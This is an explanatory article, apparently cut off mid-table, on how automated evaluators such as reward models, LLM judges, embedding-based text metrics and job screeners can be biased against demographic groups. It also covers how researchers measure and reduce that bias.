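# Fairness and Group Bias in Automated Evaluation Systems

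## What automated evaluators are and when one is unfair

An automated evaluator is a program that assigns a score, label or ranking to a text or a person. Some evaluators grade the output of other programs, such as a machine translation or a chatbot's answer. Others grade people's writing, such as student essays and comments on news sites, or the people themselves, such as job applicants. Companies, schools and researchers use them because human graders are slow and expensive, but a flawed evaluator can repeat the same error across millions of cases. Fairness research examines whether evaluators give some demographic groups, or some kinds of output, lower marks than others of equal merit.

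### Five kinds of evaluator

A text-quality metric is a formula or model that compares a generated text with a reference text, usually written by a person. BLEU, a metric from machine translation research, counts how many short word sequences in the generated text also occur in the reference. Researchers use the resulting score to decide which of two systems is better. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method suits translation more than open-ended writing, because a good answer may share few words with the reference.

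Toxicity classifiers need no reference. They give a comment a score that represents how likely readers are to find it hateful, rude or threatening. A website can then hide or delete comments that score above a threshold, or send them to a human moderator. Developers also run these classifiers on the output of language models (programs that learn to produce text from large collections of it) and on the text they plan to use for training.

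A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which developers use to train a language model. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, set out the usual procedure. A language model writes two responses to a prompt $x$, and a person picks the better one. Write $y_0$ for the chosen response, $y_1$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the reward model's score. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the loss

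$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_0)-r(x,y_1)\big),$$

averaged over all the comparisons. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the chosen response scores one point above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31; if it scores one point below, the loss is about 1.31. Training therefore pushes preferred responses up and rejected ones down. In the next stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Nothing in the loss concerns groups, so any group preference in the human choices can pass into the reward model and from there into the finished system.

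An LLM judge is a large language model that scores a text or chooses the better of two. It receives an instruction, one or more candidate responses and a prompt that explains how to grade, and it returns a score, a ranking or a verdict, often with written reasons. Developers use LLM judges to rank models and to decide which version to release. Zhou and colleagues also count reward models as judges, calling them "discriminative" and LLM judges "generative".

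Finally, some automated evaluators score people. They take a résumé, an interview recording or an exam essay and produce a score, a rank or a pass-or-fail result, which decides who gets an interview, a grade or a promotion. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination.

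### Bias and plain error

Zhou and colleagues wrote their definition of bias for LLM judges, but it fits all five kinds of evaluator. Let $Q$ stand for the qualities of a response that matter to the task, and $Z$ for attributes that do not, such as length, tone, layout or the writer's race. A fair score depends on $Q$ alone:

$$J = f(Q).$$

A biased score also moves with $Z$:

$$J = f(Q, Z).$$

One can test which formula describes an evaluator by holding $Q$ fixed and varying $Z$. If the score shifts systematically, the evaluator is biased. (The full definition also includes a term for context, such as a note in the judge's prompt that most people prefer the second answer.) In one illustration, two responses compare 0.9 with 0.11, and the correct response opens with the sentence "I am a woman." If a judge picks the wrong response but picks the correct one when that sentence is removed, the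 identity cue changed its choice.

A judge can also make mistakes because it lacks knowledge or reasons poorly, rather than because of an irrelevant attribute. Suppose one response says the square root of 36 is 6, and another says it is 7 and explains that 7 times 7 equals 36. A judge that prefers the second response has misjudged $Q$. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for counting such mistakes as bias. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, counts only verdicts that were correct before the irrelevant attribute changed. Accuracy is a poor guide to bias. For example, two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B had accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0%, but the first reversed 23.3% of its correct verdicts and the second 11.4%.

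Bias and error are harder to tell apart in practice. Suppose an essay scorer was trained on little African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The scorer may then misread essays in AAE more often than essays in mainstream American English. Each misreading is an error about $Q$, but the errors correlate with $Z$ and fall mostly on one group of writers.

The formula doesn't determine what belongs in $Q$, so somebody also has to decide that. Dialect has no bearing on whether a comment is a threat, so for a toxicity classifier it belongs in $Z$. In an exam on formal written English, the examiners may count dialect as part of the task and put it in $Q$. For employment, Burrows asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

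Dependence on $Z$ often arises by accident, from patterns in the training data, but someone can also introduce it on purpose. In data poisoning, an attacker alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. For example, an attacker who relabelled one group's good essays as poor could cause an essay scorer to mark that group down.

### Three tests of fairness

Nobody can simply read $f$ off a large model, so researchers examine its scores. The most common check on language models is the counterfactual test. It changes only the identity cue, such as a name, a pronoun, a statement of identity or a dialect, and checks whether the score stays the same:

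$$J(x_a) = J(x_b),$$

where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the same text with a cue for group $a$ and for group $b$. Over many texts, researchers report the average shift or the share of verdicts that flip. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes a measure of the latter sort, the Unfairness Score: the fraction of individuals whose predicted label would change along with their group. The test needs no answer key, since whatever the right score is, it should be the same for both versions.

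That holds only if the swap doesn't change the answer's quality. An out-of-place "I am a woman" may make an answer slightly worse, so it is safer to compare that answer with one that says "I am a man" than with one that has no such sentence. Dialect is harder to test because rewriting an answer in another dialect changes many words at once.

Song and colleagues object more broadly that people seldom state their group when they write to a chatbot, and that different groups may ask different questions, so there may be no cue to swap. An evaluator that ignores explicit cues also passes the test. For example, a résumé screener that ignores names but deducts points for employment gaps will pass every name swap. If one group has more gaps, perhaps because its members more often care for children, the screener will still reject more of that group. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the gaps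 are relevant to the job.

A stricter idea with a similar name comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, who used the prediction of success in law school as their example. They call a decision fair to an individual if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where that individual belonged to another demographic group. In symbols,

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\big).$$

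Here $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $A$ the person's group, $X$ the observed features and $U$ the unobserved background factors. The subscript $A\leftarrow a'$ means "had the group been $a'$". Unlike a name swap, this counterfactual allows for the fact that an applicant from another group might also have had a different school, neighbourhood and test scores, and a causal model is needed to specify how these would change.

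*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) classes this as a standard for individuals, finer-grained than causal measures that compare whole groups. Applying it requires a causal model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. Two auditors who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same evaluator.

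Demographic parity drops the imagined worlds and compares group averages. Song and colleagues write it for reward models as

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[J(x)\mid A] - \mathbb{E}[J(x)\mid B]\,\big| \le \epsilon,$$

where $A$ and $B$ now stand for two groups and $\epsilon$ is the largest gap that one is willing to tolerate. For a pass-or-fail evaluator, the averages are simply pass rates. Parity can expose the résumé screener that a name swap would clear. It is also close kin to the causal standard: *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) states the thesis in its title. Song and colleagues accept that equivalence for ordinary classification but deny that it extends to cue swapping, which leaves out the background factors $U$.

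Parity for reward models is defined only for groups with equal true quality, $Q$. If $Q$ differs between groups, a gap in scores may reflect that difference. An evaluator can also satisfy parity while passing the wrong people, as long as it passes the right number from each group.

Reward models are trained only to compare responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt therefore changes neither the training loss nor which of those responses reinforcement learning favours. If two groups ask different questions, a gap between their average scores does not necessarily mean that either group gets worse answers. The gap does matter when developers apply a single cut-off to all prompts, for instance to filter training data.

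Equal accuracy across groups brings in the correct judgment, $Y$:

$$P\big(J(x)=Y\mid A\big) = P\big(J(x)=Y\mid B\big).$$

For a reward model or an LLM judge, $Y$ is usually a person's choice between two responses, and accuracy is the share of choices that the evaluator matches. Unlike parity, this test allows for real differences in quality. But it can't detect bias in $Y$ itself. If human raters marked one group down unfairly, an evaluator that copies them exactly is 100% accurate for every group. The test also doesn't distinguish between passing someone who falls short and rejecting someone who qualifies, although these mistakes have very different consequences.

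### The same pass rates under different tests

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B take a test, and a program passes 60 from A and 45 from B. The selection-rate ratio is a group's pass rate divided by the highest group pass rate. For group B it is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, so the program fails parity. Whether the program judged anyone wrongly depends on how many people meet the standard, and the table shows four possibilities.

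| What the program does | Meet the standard (A, B) | Pass (A, B) | Ratio | Accuracy (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges everyone correctly | 60, 45 | 60, 45 | 0.75 | 100%, 100% |
| Rejects 15 qualified people in B | 60, 60 | 60, 45 | 0.75 | 100%, 85% |
| Passes 15 unqualified people in A and rejects 15 qualified people in B | 45, 60 | 60, 45 | 0.75 | 85%, 85% |
| Passes 15 unqualified people in B | 60, 45 | 60, 60 | 1.00 | 100%, 85% |

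If exactly the people who pass meet the standard, accuracy is equal and only parity fails. If 60 people in B meet the standard instead of 45 and the program's decisions stay the same, accuracy is no longer equal, because the program rejects 15 qualified people in B. Parity still fails, since it depends only on pass rates. Reversing both results requires the program's decisions to change too. For example, if it passes 60 people in B although only 45 qualify, parity holds but accuracy is unequal.

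B fares worst when the program wrongly passes 15 people in A and wrongly rejects 15 in B. Every mistake then favours A, but the accuracy test does not detect this, so it helps to report wrongful passes and wrongful rejections separately for each group.

A better program could not avoid this conflict, because an evaluator that judges everyone correctly must pass each group at the rate its members qualify. Where those rates differ, perfect accuracy rules out parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* points to more general proofs that certain definitions of fairness cannot all be met at once. The figures in the table cannot show whether the evaluator passes the counterfactual test, which would require scoring the same papers again with different names at the top.

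Under US federal employment guidelines from 1978, the EEOC (2024) generally treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact" on the group with the lower rate. The program that passes 60 and 45 fails this rule of thumb, known as the four-fifths rule. Adverse impact alone does not prove discrimination, because an employer can defend the procedure with evidence that it measures something the job needs, which is in effect an argument about $Q$.

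The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. If 12 of 20 people in A and 9 of 20 in B pass, the ratio is again 0.75, but chance could easily produce a gap of three people. With 10,000 people in each group and pass rates of 60% and 50%, the ratio is 0.83, which is above the 0.8 threshold, but regulators may still find adverse impact because chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The ratio can also be high when nearly everyone passes, even if one group fails much more often. Pass rates of 98% and 90% give a ratio of 0.92, although the second group fails five times as often as the first.

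The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how this kind of assessment might apply to selection tools that use AI. The EEOC has since moved to rescind the guidelines behind the rule, and SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported in December 2026 that the agency had approved a final rule doing so. When the plan to rescind them became public in July, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explained that employers would remain liable under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the underlying statute, for procedures with an unjustified adverse impact.

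### Lost opportunities and demeaning portrayal

Pass rates measure one kind of harm, which researchers call allocative. It is the loss of something a person could have had, such as a job, a grade, a loan or an audience for a post. Burrows warns of this harm when she says that automated tools can shut out qualified workers on the basis of race, sex, ethnicity or disability.

Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, insults or omits a group. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to stories in which the nurse is a woman and the surgeon is a man. A language model trained on those scores will write such stories more often for every user, even though the reward model rejects no applicants. Zhou and colleagues warn that biased reward signals may spread or even amplify unfair behaviour in this way. One evaluator can do both kinds of harm. A toxicity classifier that gives a high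 score to a plain statement of someone's religion treats the religion as offensive, and it may also lead a platform to remove the post.

A selection-rate ratio cannot measure demeaning portrayal, because there are no pass or fail decisions to compare. Researchers have to measure what the texts contain, and for large samples they often use another automated evaluator, which may itself be biased.

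## Stereotypes in word embeddings and in the text metrics built on them

BLEU and other word-overlap metrics give no credit for a synonym, such as "physician" where the reference has "doctor". Newer metrics compare meanings using embeddings, which are numbers that a program derives from how people use words. Embeddings also reflect stereotypes in the text, such as who appears as a nurse and who as a surgeon. Researchers began measuring these stereotypes in word embeddings in about 2016, and in the metrics several years later.

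### Words as vectors

A word embedding represents each word by a vector, often a list of 300 numbers. A program learns the vectors from a large collection of text and gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.96.

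Differences between vectors carry meaning too. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to x" by arithmetic. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" with "homemaker". They used an embedding of 3 million words and phrases from Google News articles, produced by the widely used word2vec algorithm.

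Developers were already using embeddings in web search and to parse CVs. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching for a computer science doctoral student among pages that differ only in the student's name. The embedding places computing terms closer to male names, so the search engine could rank John's page above Mary's, which would fail the counterfactual test.

One analogy might be a fluke, so the researchers had the program generate its own. It scored every pair of words $x$ and $y$ by

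$$S(x,y)=\cos\big(\overrightarrow{\text{she}}-\overrightarrow{\text{he}},\;\vec{x}-\vec{y}\big)\quad\text{if } \|\vec{x}-\vec{y}\|\le 1,$$

and gave the pair zero otherwise. A high score means that $x$ differs from $y$ in the same direction as "she" differs from "he". The limit on length excludes pairs that have little else in common. Ten US crowd workers then judged each of the 150 best pairs. For 29 pairs, or 19%, at least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype; "nurse" and "surgeon" was one, "sewing" and "carpentry" another. Workers rated 72 pairs as appropriate, such as "queen" and "king".

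### Removing the gender direction

A single pair of words is an unreliable guide to gender, since "man", for instance, is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including "she" and "he" and "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector from the other in each. They then looked for the direction along which these differences varied most. One direction accounted for far more of the variation than any other, and they treated this direction, $g$, as gender. Their measure of direct bias is the average size of the cosine between $g$ and the words that ought to be neutral, a set they call $N$:

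$$\text{DirectBias}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(\vec{w},g)|.$$

The average absolute cosine similarity between the words for 327 occupations and the embedding's gender direction was 0.08. Each occupation's position on the line from "she" to "he" had a correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the job was.

The repair has two main steps. The first, neutralise, removes the gender component from every neutral word and restores the vector to length 1:

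$$\vec{w}\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\vec{w}-(\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g}{\|\vec{w}-(\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g\|}.$$

If $g$ is the first axis and "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the new vector is (0, 1, 0).

The second step, equalise, handles pairs that do differ by gender, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It averages the two vectors, removes the gender component from the average to get $\nu$, and places the two words at

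$$\nu\pm\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g.$$

After equalization, the vectors for "grandmother" and "grandfather" differ only along the gender direction $g$. "Babysit" no longer has a component in that direction, so it is equally similar to both words. Equalization also removes some useful distinctions, such as the special sense of "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation".

Removing gender bias from word embeddings requires deciding which words may keep their gender associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 218 such words from dictionary definitions, trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449, and treated the rest of the vocabulary as gender-neutral.

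After the repair, crowd workers judged 6% of the program's new analogies to be stereotyped, down from 19%. The program now completed "He is to doctor as she is to x" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

Gender can also link two gender-neutral words. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. Such examples looked better after the repair, but the researchers had no ground truth for measuring the improvement.

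Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of the bias remained. They took the 500 neutral words with the strongest female association in the original embedding and the 500 with the strongest male association. A clustering algorithm, given no information about gender, then sorted the repaired vectors for these words into two groups. The groups matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the repair and about 50% expected by chance. In a second test, a classifier trained on 1,000 repaired vectors predicted the original associations of 4,000 other words with 88.9% accuracy.

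The repair changes a word's position relative to "he" and "she" but hardly changes its position relative to other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours are still "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg got similar results for a second method, which trains the embedding from scratch and is meant to confine gender to one number that developers can delete. They warn that a résumé classifier could still learn from stereotyped words to favour men, even if gender is never explicitly mentioned.

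### The Word Embedding Association Test

Bolukbasi's method needs a direction that represents the group, and not every kind of bias has one. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced a more general measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. For example, people pair flowers with pleasant words faster than with unpleasant ones. WEAT uses cosine similarities between word vectors instead of reaction times.

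The test takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as science words and arts words, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as male and female terms. The association score of one word $w$ is its average similarity to $A$ minus its average similarity to $B$:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a})-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b}).$$

The effect size compares the two target sets and divides by the standard deviation of the scores over all the target words:

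$$d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std-dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}.$$

Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, with "he" at (1, 0) and "she" at (0, 1). If a word's vector $(p, q)$ has length 1, its association score is $p - q$.

| Word | Set | Vector | Association with "he" over "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| physics | science | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.68 |
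| chemistry | science | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.20 |
| poetry | arts | (0.60, 0.80) | −0.20 |
| dance | arts | (0.28, 0.96) | −0.68 |

The science words average 0.44 and the arts words −0.44, a difference of 0.88. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is 0.58, so $d$ is about 1.52. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the same work, points out that the effect size cannot exceed 2.

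To check whether chance could explain a result, WEAT splits the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Four words can be split in only six ways, so this example could never be statistically significant. The published tests had between 6 and 32 words in each target set.

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten such tests on an embedding made with GloVe, another common algorithm, from 840 billion words of web text. All ten reproduced the human findings, with effect sizes from 1.06 to 1.81. The largest effect linked male names with careers and female names with family. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41.

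They also tested names from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except for the names, to 1,300 job advertisements. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. In the embedding, those names were again closer to pleasant words. This doesn't show that a screener built on the embedding would reject the same people, because WEAT doesn't test decisions about applicants.

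Some of the associations are statistically accurate. Across 50 occupations, the embedding's association of each job with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in the United States in 2015. This accuracy does not justify an evaluator's use of the associations, because the proportion of nurses who are women does not show whether a particular sentence about a nurse is well translated, or whether a particular man would be a good nurse.

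An effect size does not show how strong the associations are or which attribute each group is closer to. If every association in the table were ten times weaker, $d$ would still be 1.52, because the standard deviation would shrink as well. Adding the same amount to all four associations would not change it either. *ML-EAT* (2024) discusses an effect of 1.21 that Caliskan and colleagues reported for young people's names against old people's names. Both sets of names were closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, and the young names were closer still, so the effect does not mean that old names are linked with unpleasant words. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

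### Tracing a stereotype to its documents

Embeddings learn their associations from text, so in principle one could find out which documents are responsible. The direct way is to delete a document, train the embedding again and see how far the bias moves. If $B(w)$ is the bias of the original embedding and $B(\tilde{w})$ the bias without the document, the document's contribution is

$$\Delta B = B(w)-B(\tilde{w}).$$

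Retraining once for each of a million documents is impractical. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, worked out an approximation for GloVe. GloVe starts from a table that records how often each word occurs near each other word. For each document, their method subtracts that document's counts from the table and estimates the new vector of each affected word $i$:

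$$\tilde{w}_i\approx w_i-\frac{1}{V}H_i^{-1}\big[\nabla L(\tilde{X}_i)-\nabla L(X_i)\big].$$

Here $X_i$ and $\tilde{X}_i$ are the word's counts before and after the deletion, $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary, $\nabla L$ is the slope of GloVe's training loss and $H_i$ its curvature. The method needs new vectors only for the words in the WEAT lists, which makes it fast enough to rank every document. To check the ranking, Brunet and colleagues deleted sets of documents and retrained GloVe. The predicted and actual changes agreed with an $r^2$ of at least 0.985.

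They applied the method to New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, where the association of science with men and arts with women had an effect size of 1.14. Deleting the 1,000 articles that contributed most to this association, 0.07% of the total, reversed it. Deleting the top 10,000, less than 1% of the total, also cut the effect in a word2vec embedding from 1.35 to 0.11, although the researchers had chosen the articles for their influence on GloVe. Deleting articles at random made no significant difference.

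Most of the influential articles changed the bias in the direction their content would suggest. Obituaries of male scientists increased it, as did a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. An article about the pay gap in astronomy reduced it. However, many of the articles concerned astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their WEAT lists. A rare word's vector depends on few sentences, so a few articles can change it substantially. Part of the reversal may therefore reflect a weakness of WEAT, but this can't explain all of it, because science and arts words also shifted along a separately computed gender axis. An attacker who could add or remove documents could exploit the large effect of a few articles, a risk studied in research on data poisoning.

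### Do biased vectors produce biased decisions?

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey which found that, by 2020, a third of papers on bias in language technology were about embeddings. Most of this work assumed that a less biased embedding would make the programs built on it fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this assumption on hundreds of trained models.

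They trained embeddings with word2vec and with fastText, which also uses fragments of words. They then made each embedding more or less biased by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving the vectors afterwards. At each level of bias, they measured WEAT, built an application on the embedding and compared its performance across groups. The applications were coreference resolution, which works out whom a pronoun refers to, and hate speech detection in English and Spanish.

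WEAT did not consistently track application bias. In coreference resolution, the two had a moderate positive relationship with word2vec and no positive relationship with fastText. For English hate speech, the direction of the relationship in recall (the share of hateful posts that the detector catches) depended on how the researchers had altered the embedding. For gender bias in Spanish, no condition produced a positive relationship. Even before any alteration, the two algorithms gave opposite results on English tweets. The detector's precision (the share of flagged posts that really are hateful) was 10 points higher for hate aimed at men than for hate aimed at women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

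Later work has narrowed this conclusion without overturning it. The WEAT word lists may not match the words that matter in the application, so *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) took its word lists from the application's test data. The correlation with coreference bias became moderate to high, but the one with hate speech detection remained close to zero. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero left a gap of about 0.1 in coreference performance, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found that the correlation depends on the data. An embedding-level measure that had correlated strongly with application bias no longer correlated with it ($r^2$ = 0.025) when the researchers computed the measure on a different dataset. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (August 2026) still reported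 in its review of the field that an association score can change while a system's behaviour stays the same.

A WEAT score is therefore weak evidence of whether an evaluator is fair. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise researchers to test the application directly.

### From vectors to scores

By 2022, developers had largely moved from fixed embeddings to pretrained language models such as BERT, which give a word a different vector in each sentence. BERTScore, a popular text-quality metric, uses these vectors to match the words of a candidate text with the words of a reference. It agrees with human judges better than BLEU does. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) directly tested whether BERTScore and four similar metrics reward stereotypes.

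Each test item consists of one reference and two candidates that differ only in an identity word. In one item, the reference describes a carpenter making a desk for a clerk "because the clerk needed a desk". One candidate replaces the second mention of the clerk with "she", and the other uses "he". Nothing in the reference indicates the clerk's gender, so a fair metric would give both candidates the same score. BERTScore gave the "she" candidate 70.14 and the "he" candidate 38.87.

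These are rescaled scores. Different metrics use different scales, so the researchers converted each raw score $S$ using the lowest and highest scores that the metric gave on the dataset:

$$\hat{S}=100\times\frac{S-S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}.$$

The gap of 31 points is therefore nearly a third of BERTScore's whole range on these items. Most candidates in such a dataset are close to their references, so the range is probably narrow and the gap in raw scores much smaller. The bias of a metric is the average gap over all $N$ pairs:

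$$\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\hat{S}_{i,1}-\hat{S}_{i,2}\big|.$$

The gap counts as bias whichever candidate scores higher, so this number measures sensitivity to the identity word and does not necessarily show a preference for stereotypes. The examples do suggest such a preference. For a sentence in which a chief tips a housekeeper because the chief was satisfied, BERTScore gave "he" 63.43 and "she" 42.97, so it does not simply favour "she". In another example, MoverScore, a metric that works much like BERTScore, matched "she" with "nurse" in the reference but "he" only with "the", so the old association between "nurse" and "she" also appears in a quality metric.

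On 396 gender pairs, the five newer metrics had average gaps of about 7 to 21 points, while five word-overlap metrics, including BLEU, had gaps under 1.3. The reference contains neither "she" nor "he", so BLEU counts either one as a single wrong word. The newer metrics were also generally more biased on race, religion, age, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. The word-overlap metrics did have relatively large gaps for age and socioeconomic status, where the swaps changed more of the wording.

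### Three designs

The five metrics use their language models in three ways. Matching metrics compare the vectors of the two texts. A regression metric adds a final layer and trains it to predict human ratings. Generation metrics calculate how probable one text is, according to the model, given the other. The carpenter and clerk example gave these scores:

| Metric | Design | "She" | "He" | Gap |
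|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | matching | 70.14 | 38.87 | 31.27 |
| MoverScore | matching | 59.00 | 28.68 | 30.32 |
| BLEURT | regression | 66.06 | 44.85 | 21.21 |
| BARTScore | generation | 71.17 | 61.59 | 9.58 |
| PRISM | generation | 93.64 | 88.73 | 4.91 |

Averaged over all six attributes, BLEURT was the most biased and the generation metrics the least. A metric's design affected bias more than the size of its underlying language model did, although very small models were somewhat less biased. *BERTScore is Unfair* suggests that BLEURT picks up extra bias from the human ratings it was trained on. The comparison covers only a few metrics of each design, so other features of those metrics may account for some of the difference.

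Most of the bias in generation metrics came from calculating the probability of the candidate given the reference, which requires the model to predict "she" or "he". Calculating the probability of the reference given the candidate produced much less bias, and *BERTScore is Unfair* recommends using only that calculation.

### Debiasing a metric

One remedy is to replace the metric's language model with a version that already has less gender bias. Google's Zari models include a version of BERT trained on text with the gendered words swapped. Using it reduced BERTScore's gender gap from 4.39 to 2.09 and MoverScore's from 6.68 to 1.86. But few models have such a replacement, and training one is expensive.

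The alternative in *BERTScore is Unfair* is a debiasing adapter, a small trainable module added to each layer of the language model while the original parameters stay fixed. Training pairs an original sentence $c_1$ with a copy $c_2$ in which "he" has become "she", or "Michael" has become "Elizabeth", and with a neutral reference $r$. If $M$ is the metric with adapters, one part of the loss penalises any difference between the two scores:

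$$\big(M(c_1,r)-M(c_2,r)\big)^2.$$

Without a second part, the metric could satisfy this by giving every text the same score. The researchers therefore also penalised any departure from the original metric, $M_0$, on ordinary sentence pairs $(p,h)$:

$$\big(M_0(p,h)-M(p,h)\big)^2.$$

The adapters reduced the gender gap by 36% to 65%. The gap fell most in a version of BLEURT, from 29.97 to 10.46. That version's correlation with human judgments of translations rose from 0.766 to 0.807, while BARTScore's correlation with human judgments of summaries fell from 0.325 to 0.307.

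The training covered only gender and compared only texts that differ in an explicitly gendered word. Gonen and Goldberg's objection may apply here too, because a metric can learn to score texts with "she" and "he" alike and still give lower scores to topics or phrasing associated with women.

### Captions and translations

Gender bias in caption metrics also differs by design. CLIPScore judges a caption by comparing it directly with the image, using a model trained on images and text. *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (2023) compared it with five word-overlap metrics, measuring how accurately each distinguished good captions from bad ones for images of men and images of women. This tests for equal accuracy across groups, whereas *BERTScore is Unfair* used a counterfactual test. CLIPScore was biased on more than half of the word lists, while the word-overlap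 metrics showed no gender bias. Combining CLIPScore with CIDEr, one of the word-overlap metrics, reduced the bias.

The most thorough recent tests have been on translation. Many current translation metrics compare the translation with the source sentence, without a reference translation, a task known as quality estimation. Gender causes difficulty when the English doesn't specify it but the target language requires it. For example, Italian has masculine and feminine words for "academic".

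Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested 11 metrics on translations from English into eight languages. Seven were specialised models from the CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX families, and four were general language models with a grading prompt (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B). Professional translators had written a masculine and a feminine version of each sentence that differed only in the gendered words. When the source did not indicate gender, most metrics in most languages gave the masculine version a significantly higher score. The gap was wider in larger CometKiwi models. Most metrics also gave lower scores to gender-neutral translations, although these are the most faithful to an ambiguous source.

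Some sentences reveal the person's gender, so only one version is correct. Ten of the 11 metrics, all but CometKiwi 23 XXL, still chose the wrong form more often for women, at 1.13 to 1.81 times the rate for men. GPT-4o was wrong 16% of the time, and 1.15 times as often for women as for men.

The overall error rate can fall while the disparity between genders grows. In another test, only the preceding sentence revealed the person's gender. When Zaranis and colleagues gave CometKiwi 22 that sentence in English, its error rate was 28%, slightly lower for women than for men. When they translated the sentence into the target language first, the error rate fell to 19%, but the rate for women was 6.68 times the rate for men. A small gap in average scores can also be misleading. Mistral 7B gave masculine and feminine versions almost the same average score when gender was ambiguous, with a ratio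 of 0.9961. But it did not score the correct form higher in 74% of the cases where gender was clear, so its average scores may be close only because it is barely sensitive to gendered words.

In *FairQE*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested five metrics on translations of sentences that leave gender open, in six languages. They divided the average score of the feminine translations by that of the masculine ones, and the ratio was below 1 for every metric in every language. The table gives the ratios for French and German. It also shows how often each metric preferred the correct form in German and Hindi when the source specified gender.

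| Metric | Feminine/masculine score, French | Feminine/masculine score, German | Correct form, German | Correct form, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi 22 | 0.978 | 0.994 | 99.2% | 55.3% |
| COMETKiwi 23 XL | 0.903 | 0.991 | 98.7% | 73.1% |
| MetricX 24 L | 0.971 | 0.991 | 97.6% | 74.0% |
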